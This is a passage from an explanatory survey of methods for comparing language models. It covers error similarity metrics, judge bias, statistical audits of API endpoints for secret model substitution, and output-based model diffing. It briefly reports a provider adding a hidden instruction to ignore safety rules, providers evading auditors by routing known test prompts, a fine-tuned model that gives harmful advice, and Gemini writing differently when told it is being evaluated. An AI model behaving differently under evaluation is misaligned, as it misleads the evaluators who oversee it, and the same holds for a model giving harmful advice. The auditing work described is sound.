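Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks). The trend appeared in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro.

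The trend was steeper among models trained further to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues suggest this is because developers use similar data for this step. Overconfidence may also contribute, because these models gave more extreme probabilities than their accuracy justified. But overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, since a version of CAPA that ignored the probabilities showed the same overall trend.

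One check, the Jensen–Shannon distance, did not support the trend. It compares two models' probabilities without adjusting for accuracy, and it stayed flat as capability rose. This is surprising because higher accuracy alone should make models look more alike on that measure. The strength of the convergence probably depends on how one measures it.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern using a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Among 71 models on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, it was 60%, against 33%. Pairs agreed more often if they had the same developer, the same basic architecture or a similar size. More accurate pairs also agreed more often, even after the researchers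 allowed for those factors.

Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Two Llama models, one built on the language-only version of the other's family, did so on 97%. The 99.87% match suggests that text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 have some common origin, though the answers don't show what it is.

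### Judges and majority votes

Shared mistakes distort any evaluation in which a language model grades answers without an answer key. Suppose a judge that would itself score 90% grades two models that are also right 90% of the time, and accepts only the answers that match its own. It would give 94% to a model that shares 70% of its errors, with the same wrong answer each time, and about 81% to a model whose errors are independent of its own.

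Kim and colleagues used the Helm data to simulate judges of this kind. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when it had got the question wrong itself.

Goel and colleagues had nine models use only their own knowledge to judge 39 other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions. A judge's scores correlated with its CAPA similarity to the models it judged, at 0.84 on average. Some of this correlation was due to accuracy, since a weak model can't make very similar mistakes to a strong judge. When the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge.

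In Goel and colleagues' most striking example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of free-text answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the two models had scored 41% and 51% on the multiple-choice version. The smaller model may have deserved some of its lead, because a panel of judges with access to the official answers confirmed that Qwen2.5 models did unusually well in free text. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that similarity causes the bias, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without harming its capabilities. Still, picking a judge from a different company evidently doesn't guarantee a fair score. Kim and colleagues advise checking each pair of judge and model against questions with known answers.

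Shared mistakes also make majority votes less accurate. If fifteen models each scored 80% and made independent errors, their majority would be correct more than 99% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that chose the same wrong option often outvoted those that were right.

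Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites earlier work that typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The comparison with people is therefore fair only if the questions they answered had equally surprising outcomes.

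### Do shared mistakes reveal a shared mechanism?

Geirhos and colleagues introduced chance-adjusted agreement (κ) to test whether image-recognition networks work like human vision. They compared 16 networks' answers with people's answers on the same pictures. Some of the pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, κ averaged 0.33 between pairs of people, but was only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, also had a κ of 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50.

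Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and these networks very likely use different strategies, and that the networks use fairly similar strategies to one another. The evidence for the difference is stronger than the evidence for the similarity. Systems with the same strategy should find the same pictures hard, so a κ near zero is evidence against a shared strategy. A high κ is expected if the strategy is shared, but it may have other causes. Geirhos and colleagues point out that Quicksort and Mergesort, two ways to sort a list, follow different steps but always give the same result. The two XOR circuits described earlier also agree on every input but share no neurons.

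Goel and colleagues cite this work to support a stronger claim, that models' mistakes can be a proxy for whether their internal mechanisms are similar. This is reasonable only if different mechanisms rarely produce the same mistakes, and we cannot establish that from error counts alone.

Two systems can have a low κ even when their mechanisms are the same, as with the two identical copies that get a CAPA of 0. When a model chooses at random between options it assigns equal probability, its errors in one run won't match its errors in the next.

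Comparing a model with itself is a useful test because the weights are known to be the same. In *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the same factual questions in 20 languages. The models mostly agreed more with themselves across languages than with other models in the same language. Shared weights therefore do make mistakes more similar. But the agreement across languages was far from complete, and it was higher in mathematics and science than in the humanities.

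We can also learn more from outputs by changing the inputs. In *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, Rawal and Toneva (2023) describe two filters for offensive text, one for general use and one for children. Each filter is given "This game is a killer" and then the same sentence with "slayer" instead of "killer". The general filter accepts both sentences and the children's filter rejects both. Their answers never agree, but neither filter's answer changes with the synonym, which suggests a similarity that κ would not detect. When Rawal and Toneva compared the language model BERT with a smaller model trained to imitate it, the smaller model had kept more of BERT's insensitivity to synonyms than of its insensitivity to typing errors.

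### Other causes of shared mistakes

Some questions are harder than others for almost any system, and this alone produces shared errors. Suppose that two models always answer 800 of a test's 1,000 questions correctly, and each has an independent 50% chance on the other 200. Both models score 90%, and their κ is 0.44. That figure doesn't show that they share a mechanism, because it results entirely from both models finding the same 200 questions hard.

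Wrong answer keys can have a similar effect. If the key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, the test counts a shared mistake. For example, if 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong and both models always give the true answer to those questions, the test counts 50 shared mistakes on them, even if the models' other errors are independent.

| Score of both models | κ |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.47 |

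In this example, similarity rises with accuracy even though the models are not converging, because wrong answer keys account for a larger share of the remaining measured errors as real errors disappear. Ambiguous questions have the same effect if capable models prefer one defensible answer and the key lists another. A fault rate of 5% is a reasonable assumption, since OpenAI's audits found higher rates in two coding benchmarks.

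Goel and colleagues' data provide some evidence that wrong answer keys are not the main explanation. Questions with wrong keys should be among those that the fewest models answer "correctly", and similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions. However, that check averaged over strong and weak models, and wrong keys should mostly affect similarity among strong ones. Correcting the keys and recalculating the trend would be a better test.

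Shared training data is the most plausible cause of many shared mistakes. Two networks can learn and repeat a false statement that is common on the web, even if they retrieve it with different circuits. Goel and colleagues compared Falcon Mamba, which has an unusual architecture, with transformers of similar accuracy. The instruction-tuned version had a CAPA of 0.11 with its own developer's transformer and 0.06 to 0.07 with two from other companies. This suggests that data and training matter more than architecture, though the comparison covers very few models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested whether the models had seen the outcomes of the events they were forecasting. The correlation was 0.78 after excluding questions that showed signs of this, so leaked outcomes did not cause it. The models may still have learned their general expectations from the same sources.

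### Maps of many models

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, and 32 models make 496 pairs. Some researchers therefore calculate a distance for each pair and draw a map that places similar models close together.

In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) gave 10,000 prompts from 13 benchmarks to 32 models, including several available only through an API. They used another model to convert each response into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers meant to be similar for texts with similar meanings. They defined the distance between two models as the straight-line distance between their embeddings for the same prompt, averaged over all prompts. This method requires only the text of the responses, not an answer key.

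Models from the same family tended to cluster. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family, compared with about 5 if neighbours were random. The closest pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, at a distance of 6.8, while GPT-2's average distance from the others was about 88.5. Qiao and colleagues found much the same ordering of distances when they repeated the analysis with three other embedding models.

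They also found that newer models were closer to models from other families. GPT-2 probably exaggerates this trend, because it is the oldest model by more than three years and the most distant. But several recent GPT, Gemini and Qwen models had nearest neighbours from other companies, which is better evidence of recent convergence. Qiao and colleagues note that outputs can converge while internal representations remain different.

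With log-probabilities, researchers can compare models without generating any text. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, mapped 552 openly published models in this way. Their map is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(p, q) = average of log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)], with y drawn from p(y|x)

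It is 0 when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the earlier example, where two models answer "yes" with probabilities 0.51 and 0.99, the divergence is 1.57 when the first model is p and 0.62 when the second is. It is therefore not an ordinary distance, which would be the same in both directions.

Nobody can average over every possible response, so Oyama and colleagues took a fixed set of prompts and responses and recorded the log-probability that each model gives to each response. To see why these numbers are enough, write d for log[q(y|x) / p(y|x)], so that KL is minus the average of d. The probabilities in q must add up to 1, which means that the average of eᵈ under p is 1. For small d, eᵈ is about 1 + d + d²/2, so minus the average of d is about half the average of d². This is also about half the variance of d, which leads to

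KL ≈ (1/2N) × (squared distance between the two models' lists of log-probabilities)

where N is the number of responses and each model's own average has been subtracted from its list. For example, if one model's log-probabilities for three responses are −10, −20 and −30 and another's are −12, −20 and −31, the differences are 2, 0 and 1. Subtracting their average leaves 1, −1 and 0. The squares add up to 2, and dividing by 6 gives 0.33.

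The derivation assumes that d is small, but d is often large for whole responses. For example, one small model's average log-probability on the test set rose from −246 to −138 after further training. The distances are therefore more reliable for ranking pairs of models than for estimating KL. When Oyama and colleagues compared their ranking with one based on sampled responses, the rank correlation was 0.94 for 8 models and 0.83 for 24.

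On their map, the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families form separate regions, and neighbouring models tend to have similar benchmark scores. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt shifted the models in a broadly consistent way, as did repeating the prompt, and doing both had roughly the sum of the two effects. The two-dimensional drawing is only a rough guide, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two distorts the distances.

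A distance also doesn't show which model is right or how the two differ, so researchers have to find other ways to describe the difference in words. Embeddings may place two solutions to a mathematics problem close together even if their final answers differ. Averaging can hide rare behaviour almost completely. If two models responded identically to 9,999 prompts and their responses to one more prompt were 50 units apart, the distance between the models would be 0.005, less than a thousandth of the distance between the closest pair on Qiao and colleagues' map.

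## How can outputs show whether two services run the same model?

Two services that run the same model still return different texts because of sampling, so a customer who suspects that a provider has swapped the model has to show that the difference is larger than chance would produce. A provider can save money by quantizing a model without saying so, or by sending some requests to a smaller one. When Gao and colleagues studied nine providers of Llama models in 2024, only two disclosed any cost-saving measure that changes the outputs.

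### How many answers it takes

The usual approach is a two-sample test. The analyst collects outputs from both endpoints and rejects the null hypothesis, that both draw from the same distribution p(y|x), only if the samples differ by more than chance would explain. The analyst sets the false positive rate in advance, usually at 5%. The test's power is how often it rejects the null hypothesis when the endpoints differ.

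Suppose one endpoint answers "yes" to a question 50% of the time and the other 60%. With 390 answers from each, the standard error of the gap is about 3.6 percentage points, and the analyst rejects the null hypothesis if the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 7 points. The observed gap varies around its true value of 10 points and exceeds 7 about 80% of the time, so the test has a power of 80%. Detecting a smaller gap with the same power takes far more answers.

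| "Yes" at the first endpoint | "Yes" at the second endpoint | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 390 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% | 51% | 39,000 |

The last row applies when a provider cheats only occasionally. If the genuine model answers "yes" 50% of the time, and the provider sends 10% of requests to a substitute that answers "yes" 60% of the time, the overall rate is 51%. If a provider substitutes a tenth as often, an auditor needs about a hundred times as many requests to detect it.

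The analyst can also judge the gap with a permutation test, which needs no formula. The analyst pools all 780 answers, deals them at random into two groups of 390, records the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. If the endpoints are the same, it makes no difference which endpoint gave which answer, so the real gap should look like the shuffled ones. A gap of 10 points would appear in only about one shuffle in 200. The test works with any measure of difference, including measures for long texts.

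### Model Equality Testing

Counting identical completions doesn't work when they are long, because a few hundred may not include the same one twice. Gao and colleagues' four-step method, Model Equality Testing, counts partial matches instead.

1. Choose prompts that resemble the intended use. In their simulations, the researchers asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages.
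2. Sample about ten completions per prompt from the endpoint and ten from a trusted reference, such as the published weights. With 25 prompts, that makes 250 completions from each.
3. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets.
4. Compare it with the values it takes when there is no real difference. The analyst can get these by shuffling the labels, or by repeatedly drawing both sets from the reference. Gao and colleagues used the second way for their main results and found the same trends with shuffling.

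The MMD is

MMD = (average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 × (average k between P and Q)

where P is the reference, Q is the endpoint, and k is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two completions of the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues' kernel counts the positions at which the two completions have the same token. It is closely related to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which they differ. In the yes-or-no example, two answers from the first endpoint match 50% of the time, two from the second match 52% of the time, and one from each match 50% of the time. The MMD is therefore 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. For identical endpoints it would be 0.

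In simulations with quantized and watermarked versions of five models, the test had a median power of 77.4%. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text.) Some of Gao and colleagues' detailed results show that the test's power differed greatly between models.

| Model | Power against 4-bit weights | Power against 8-bit weights | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
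| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

For the 8-bit version of Gemma-2 9B, the test did no better than raising alarms at random, possibly because quantization barely changed the outputs. Replacing the whole model is easier to detect. The test's power was 100% for every pair of models tested except some pairs within the Llama family, where it was about 75%. The test also usually detected further training on only 1,000 examples, even when those examples were code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

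The kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in which words occur together. Suppose one endpoint returns "heads heads" or "tails tails" with equal probability, while the other chooses each word independently. Both return "heads" half the time at each position, so the MMD is 0, even though only the second endpoint ever produces "heads tails". Some kernels can detect such differences, but they needed more samples to detect most of the changes that Gao and colleagues tested.

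The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. They accepted an endpoint if it matched Meta's weights at either of two common precisions, with a false positive rate of 1%. Eleven endpoints failed, when chance would produce fewer than one failure. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper prints three Perplexity completions of a prompt about a book of interviews, and all three give the publisher and year as St. Martin's Press, 1988, while the reference completions vary. This suggests that Perplexity's settings made the outputs less random, though the test cannot identify the cause. All the endpoints run by Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded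 Together.

The choice of prompts affected how many endpoints failed. Three of the eleven endpoints passed on Wikipedia text and failed only on coding or general instructions. The researchers gave those extra prompts only to the two smaller models, so they may have missed some deviations in the larger ones.

### Testing a provider that mixes models

A dishonest provider could easily spot an auditor who repeatedly sends the same 25 prompts, and route those requests to the genuine model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using ordinary user questions and sending each one only once, but it requires the auditor to run a trusted copy of the model.

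For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one response from the endpoint and 100 from the local copy. The auditor then scores each response by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens stands. A response's score is the average logarithm of these ranks. For instance, a four-token response with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0) / 4, or about 0.27. The endpoint's response then gets a position among the local ones:

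r = (local responses with a lower score + U × local responses with the same score) / 100

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint runs the same model, its response is just one more draw from the same source, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it runs another model, its responses tend to contain tokens that the local model ranks low, and r is often close to 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the values of r are from an even spread:

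ω² = 1/(12n) + sum over i of [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

where n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest value. With four prompts, perfectly even values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and ω² would be 0.02. Values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would give 0.38.

Zhu and colleagues measured the rank test's power at every rate of substitution from 0 to 100% and averaged the results. Against a 4-bit version of Gemma-2 9B, the average power was 0.39, compared with 0.21 for the MMD test using the same 100 requests. The advantage was smaller for a Mistral model (0.59 against 0.50) and negligible for a Llama model (0.64 against 0.63). On ordinary conversations, neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions. Both did much better when the provider had secretly added an instruction to ignore safety rules, with an average power of at least 0.86 for the rank test and 0.75 for MMD. Zhu and colleagues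 have not tried their test against a provider that knows how it works.

Both tests did much worse in a later comparison, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026). *API-TAIL* points out that honest providers may also serve the same model with an added standing instruction, a penalty on repeated words or a different temperature. The temperature is a number by which the software divides the logits before converting them into probabilities, so a higher temperature weakens the preference for the most likely tokens and makes the output more random. Mei and colleagues raised each test's threshold until it tolerated 16 to 18 acceptable configurations. With that threshold and 200 requests, neither the MMD test nor the rank test ever detected a provider that replaced 10% of its responses.

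One method uses the fact that a different setting shifts all responses together, while occasional substitution makes a few responses very odd. The auditor calculates how surprising each response is under the claimed model, in standard deviations above that model's typical level. The auditor then finds the temperature at which these scores average zero, which removes most of the common shift, and counts the responses that still score above 3. For the main substitutes, this detected substitution in 10% of responses between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the length of the responses. On 26 apparently honest endpoints, the false positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. But when responses were long, the method almost never detected an older Qwen model served from its developer's platform.

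*API-TAIL* comes from TokenRhythm Technologies, a company that compared its own method with adapted versions of older, rival tests. The failure of those tests also depends on which changes the auditor tolerates. A customer who would object to a hidden temperature change has no reason to raise the threshold so far, and the older tests would then be more useful.

### Monitoring one endpoint

A customer of a closed model has no weights to compare against, but can compare the endpoint with its own past. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system for this, called Stability Monitor. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and keeps only the first token of each answer. It converts each token into a list of numbers and, for each prompt, compares the new answers with a stored baseline by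 the energy distance:

E = 2 × (average distance between old and new answers) − (average distance among old answers) − (average distance among new answers)

This has the same structure as the MMD but uses distance instead of similarity. The system sums E over the prompts and uses shuffling to judge whether the total is larger than expected by chance.

Repeated checks raise the risk of false alarms, just as comparing many models does. Six checks a day at a 5% false positive rate would produce about two false alarms a week. Stability Monitor therefore accumulates evidence over successive checks, using a statistical method designed for continuous monitoring. It reports a change only when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold, and then starts again from a new baseline.

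In tests on a local endpoint, the system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization at the next check. It needed 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. There were no false alarms, but the researchers report only a handful of changes. In real use in November 2025, the system detected a change at almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint for the model Kimi-K2, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable. In December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm coincided with a move to different hardware.

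*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a cheaper method that uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied. At a very low temperature, even a slight change to the weights can greatly change how often each token appears. Two tokens with equal logits each appear half the time, but at a temperature of 0.01, raising one logit by only 0.05 makes that token about 148 times as likely as the other. The method performed as well as tests that use log-probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the best text-only alternatives. Leshin and colleagues object that the analyst has to find suitable prompts for each endpoint, and perhaps again after every change.

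### Identifying the model behind a reseller

Resellers of closed models may also substitute a different model for the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to models such as GPT-5, often for people in countries where the developer doesn't sell access. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. If a service substituted another model, a paper that relied on it may have reported results for the wrong model.

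The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with LLMmap, a program that sends specially designed questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints (45.8%) matched a different model from the one advertised. One service's GPT-4o-mini looked most like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and two services' GPT-5 looked most like another small open model, GLM-4-9B.

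The match is only the nearest entry in LLMmap's database, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as evidence of substitution, not proof. On endpoints they had set up themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. In four of the eleven mismatches, the apparent substitute was a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A provider trying to save money would be unlikely to make such a substitution, so some of these four results may be LLMmap's errors.

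An auditor with access to the developer's official service can also compare it directly with the reseller's. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but with so few self-comparisons, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 17%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses only the returned text to estimate what share of requests a service has diverted.

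The methods suit different situations.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it detects best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Repeated completions from the endpoint and a trusted source | A different model; most 4-bit versions | Some 8-bit versions; occasional substitution |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The weights, and one response per prompt | Hidden instructions; many 4-bit versions | Most 8-bit versions; occasional substitution |
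| API-TAIL | The weights, one response per prompt and a list of acceptable settings | Occasional responses from another model | Substitutes closely related to the claimed model |
| Stability Monitor | 800 short requests per check | Changes at one endpoint, including closed models | A wrong model present from the start; changes after the first token |
| LLMmap | A database of answers from known models | Which known model an endpoint most resembles | Models outside the database; quantized versions |

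### Harmless differences and misleading passes

A statistically significant difference may be trivial. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, the MMD test rejected the model in every trial, while the rank test rarely did. The service had left out the space at the start of each response, which moved every later character by one position. Restoring the space lowered the MMD test's rejection rate to 21%. Likewise, when Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties off their list of acceptable settings, their test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time.

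More samples don't solve this problem, because a large enough sample makes even a difference between 50% and 51% statistically significant. The size of the MMD is more informative but still a poor guide to quality. On a coding test, differences in MMD between endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps. A customer who cares about correct code should measure accuracy directly, as well as test whether the distribution has changed.

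An endpoint can also pass these tests on some questions and still perform much worse than the genuine model on others. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, one reseller's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the genuine model according to LLMmap, and Model Equality Testing showed no difference on mathematics or science questions. Yet the endpoint scored about 37% on a medical examination, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. Model Equality Testing did detect a difference when the researchers switched to harmful requests. They did not establish why the endpoint scored lower, and the reseller may have been running the right model with different settings.

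A pass, like other black-box evidence, covers only the prompts and period tested, and how much it rules out depends on the test's power. In the yes-or-no example, a test with 390 answers from each endpoint would miss a real gap of 10 points one time in five, and a gap of 1 point almost every time. Auditors who report a pass should also report the smallest difference their test would probably have detected.

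## How are differences found that nobody thought to test for?

An auditor who finds that two endpoints differ still has to work out how they differ. Benchmarks are little help unless somebody has already built one for the behaviour that differs. When the June 2023 version of GPT-4 began to wrap its code in formatting marks, Chen, Zaharia and Zou noticed because the marks happened to break their scoring rule. If the model had instead stopped advising users to see a doctor, their scores would have stayed the same.

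*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) gives this limitation of fixed tests as the reason for studying model diffing, the search for systematic differences between two models. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026) similarly notes that a benchmark can show that two models differ, but not where or why. In model diffing, researchers collect the responses first and decide what to measure afterwards. Some compare the models' internal features, as in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), but outputs alone can reveal a good deal.

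### VibeCheck

Much of the output-based work goes back to *VibeCheck*, a system that Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) built to measure people's impressions of a model, for example that Llama 3 is friendlier than GPT-4. VibeCheck compares two responses to the same prompt, whereas earlier programs described differences between two sets of texts or images.

It shows GPT-4o five prompts at a time, each with both models' responses, and asks for traits on which the responses differ, such as formal versus friendly. After merging the suggestions into a short list, it has two cheaper language models judge a new sample of responses. For each prompt and trait, the score is 1 if model A's response has more of the trait, −1 if model B's has more, and 0 if they are equal or the trait doesn't apply. The average over all prompts is the trait's separability score:

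separability = (prompts where A has more − prompts where B has more) / all prompts

If A is friendlier on 50 prompts out of 100, B on 20 and neither on 30, the score is (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.30. VibeCheck drops traits that barely separate the models and traits on which the two judges rarely agree. It then uses the remaining traits to train a simple classifier to predict which model wrote which response. Finally, it sends the pairs the classifier got wrong back to GPT-4o, which looks for traits not yet on the list.

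Dunlap and colleagues used the system to compare Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on votes from Chatbot Arena. Llama used more humour, formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics. The classifier identified the model correctly 80% of the time when it used the traits the system had found in the responses, compared with 72% when it used ten traits that GPT-4o had suggested as common differences between language models. Looking at the responses first didn't help to predict which one a visitor would prefer, since accuracy was only about 60% with either list.

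The system did even better on mathematics. Dunlap and colleagues kept only the questions that both GPT-4o and a large Llama model had answered correctly, so the two models had identical scores on them. The classifier still identified the model 97% of the time, largely because Llama put its steps under headings and explained them at length.

VibeCheck can miss important differences. In an earlier study, 200 people compared GPT-3.5's answers with human ones and described how they differed. VibeCheck found most of the same differences but missed that GPT-3.5 sometimes made up facts. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o, which may be poor at spotting a weakness it shares. They also warn that repeated runs can produce different lists of traits.

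### From single observations to hypotheses

By default, VibeCheck shows GPT-4o only 20 prompts in each of three rounds. A behaviour that appears in 3% of responses would occur about twice in those 60 prompts, so it could easily go unnoticed. Kempf and colleagues instead have a language model examine every pair of responses and then look for observations that recur.

1. They take 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and get one response to each prompt from each model.
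2. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two responses and notes which model shows each one more strongly.
3. A program replaces the models' names with a neutral word, converts the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones together. With the names left in, "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" might end up in separate groups.
4. Gemini summarises each group as one hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
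5. The program assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the group's descriptions named. If that model's share is below 65%, it discards the group.
6. Gemini checks the hypotheses against the original responses, and then checks those that survive against responses to 500 new prompts.

The new prompts are necessary because some patterns arise by chance. If each of 20 descriptions in a group were equally likely to name either model, one of the two would reach the 65% threshold about a quarter of the time. In the last step, the program shuffles the order of the two responses and does not show Gemini which model the hypothesis is supposed to describe.

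### Frequency and accuracy

For each new prompt, the judge's verdict J is 1 if the behaviour is present and stronger in the predicted model, −1 if it is stronger in the other model, and 0 if the judge cannot choose between them. Kempf and colleagues calculate two numbers from these verdicts:

frequency = (prompts with J = 1 or −1) / (all prompts)

accuracy = (prompts with J = 1) / (prompts with J = 1 or −1)

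Frequency is how often the hypothesis applies, and accuracy is how often it identifies the right model when it does. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

Earlier work had combined the two. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked hypotheses by how much more often one model showed the behaviour than the other. In the notation used here, a comparable score is

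combined score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.10, the same as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. The second hypothesis provides almost no information about any particular response.

A test on a model organism shows why the distinction matters. Other researchers had fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on risky financial advice, because such narrow training can also make a model harmful on unrelated subjects. Kempf and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the original, and their method produced these hypotheses, among others.

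| Hypothesis about the fine-tuned model | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its responses are much shorter | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 |
| It often invents facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 |
| It gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 |

The combined score ranks the most worrying hypothesis last. If accuracy is reported separately, an auditor can see that the harmful advice was rare but came from the fine-tuned model every time it appeared. Accuracy alone wouldn't show whether the model gave such advice once in thirty prompts or every time. The 100% accuracy is based on only 17 of the 500 prompts, so the true accuracy could be as low as 84%.

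A hypothesis's frequency also depends on its wording. A version of the harmful-advice hypothesis that also covered counter-intuitive advice and advice against common practice had a frequency of 17.2% and an accuracy of 96.5%. The choice of prompts affects frequency too. WildChat contains all kinds of everyday requests, and questions about money might have produced bad advice much more often.

Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate how interesting each hypothesis would be if true, on a scale from 1 to 5. The plain statement that the model gives dangerous advice scored 2.67, while the broader version scored 4.33. An auditor who read only the top-rated hypotheses could miss the clearest warning, so these ratings are a poor way to decide which ones to read.

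### Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

The researchers then compared the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model, with a preview from September 2025. The preview gave more structured answers, while the stable version tended to write continuous, conversational prose. Google had not documented these changes.

One hypothesis was that the preview used more tables. It applied to 11.4% of the new prompts and was right in 96.5% of those cases. Kempf and colleagues then checked the responses directly and found that the share containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The share containing equations in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%. A developer whose app can't display tables would want to know about the increase in tables before switching versions, and few benchmarks would have revealed it.

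Most of the other hypotheses in this comparison were less reliable, with an average accuracy of 63.4%, compared with more than 87% in the tests on fine-tuned models. For example, the hypothesis that the preview used clearer headings and sections applied to 87.4% of prompts but identified the right model only 70% of the time. Two releases of the same product probably differ less, and less consistently, than a model and a heavily altered copy.

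### Sparse autoencoders applied to the outputs

Jiang and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to list differences between two models. They feed both models' responses to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of about 65,000 features in this "reader" are active. Each feature has a label, such as "mentions of dogs". If that feature is active in 12% of model A's responses and 3% of model B's, the difference is 9 percentage points. A language model then turns the features with the largest differences into hypotheses. The method requires access to the reader's internals, but only to the responses of the two models being compared.

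Using this method, the researchers found that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities more often than nine other leading models. When a riddle about eggs in a carton ended by asking about a basket, Grok-4 replied that no basket had been mentioned. They also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in a more structured and academic style when its instructions began "You are being evaluated". Evaluators who compare models using tests that are recognizable as tests may therefore be measuring a style that ordinary users don't get.

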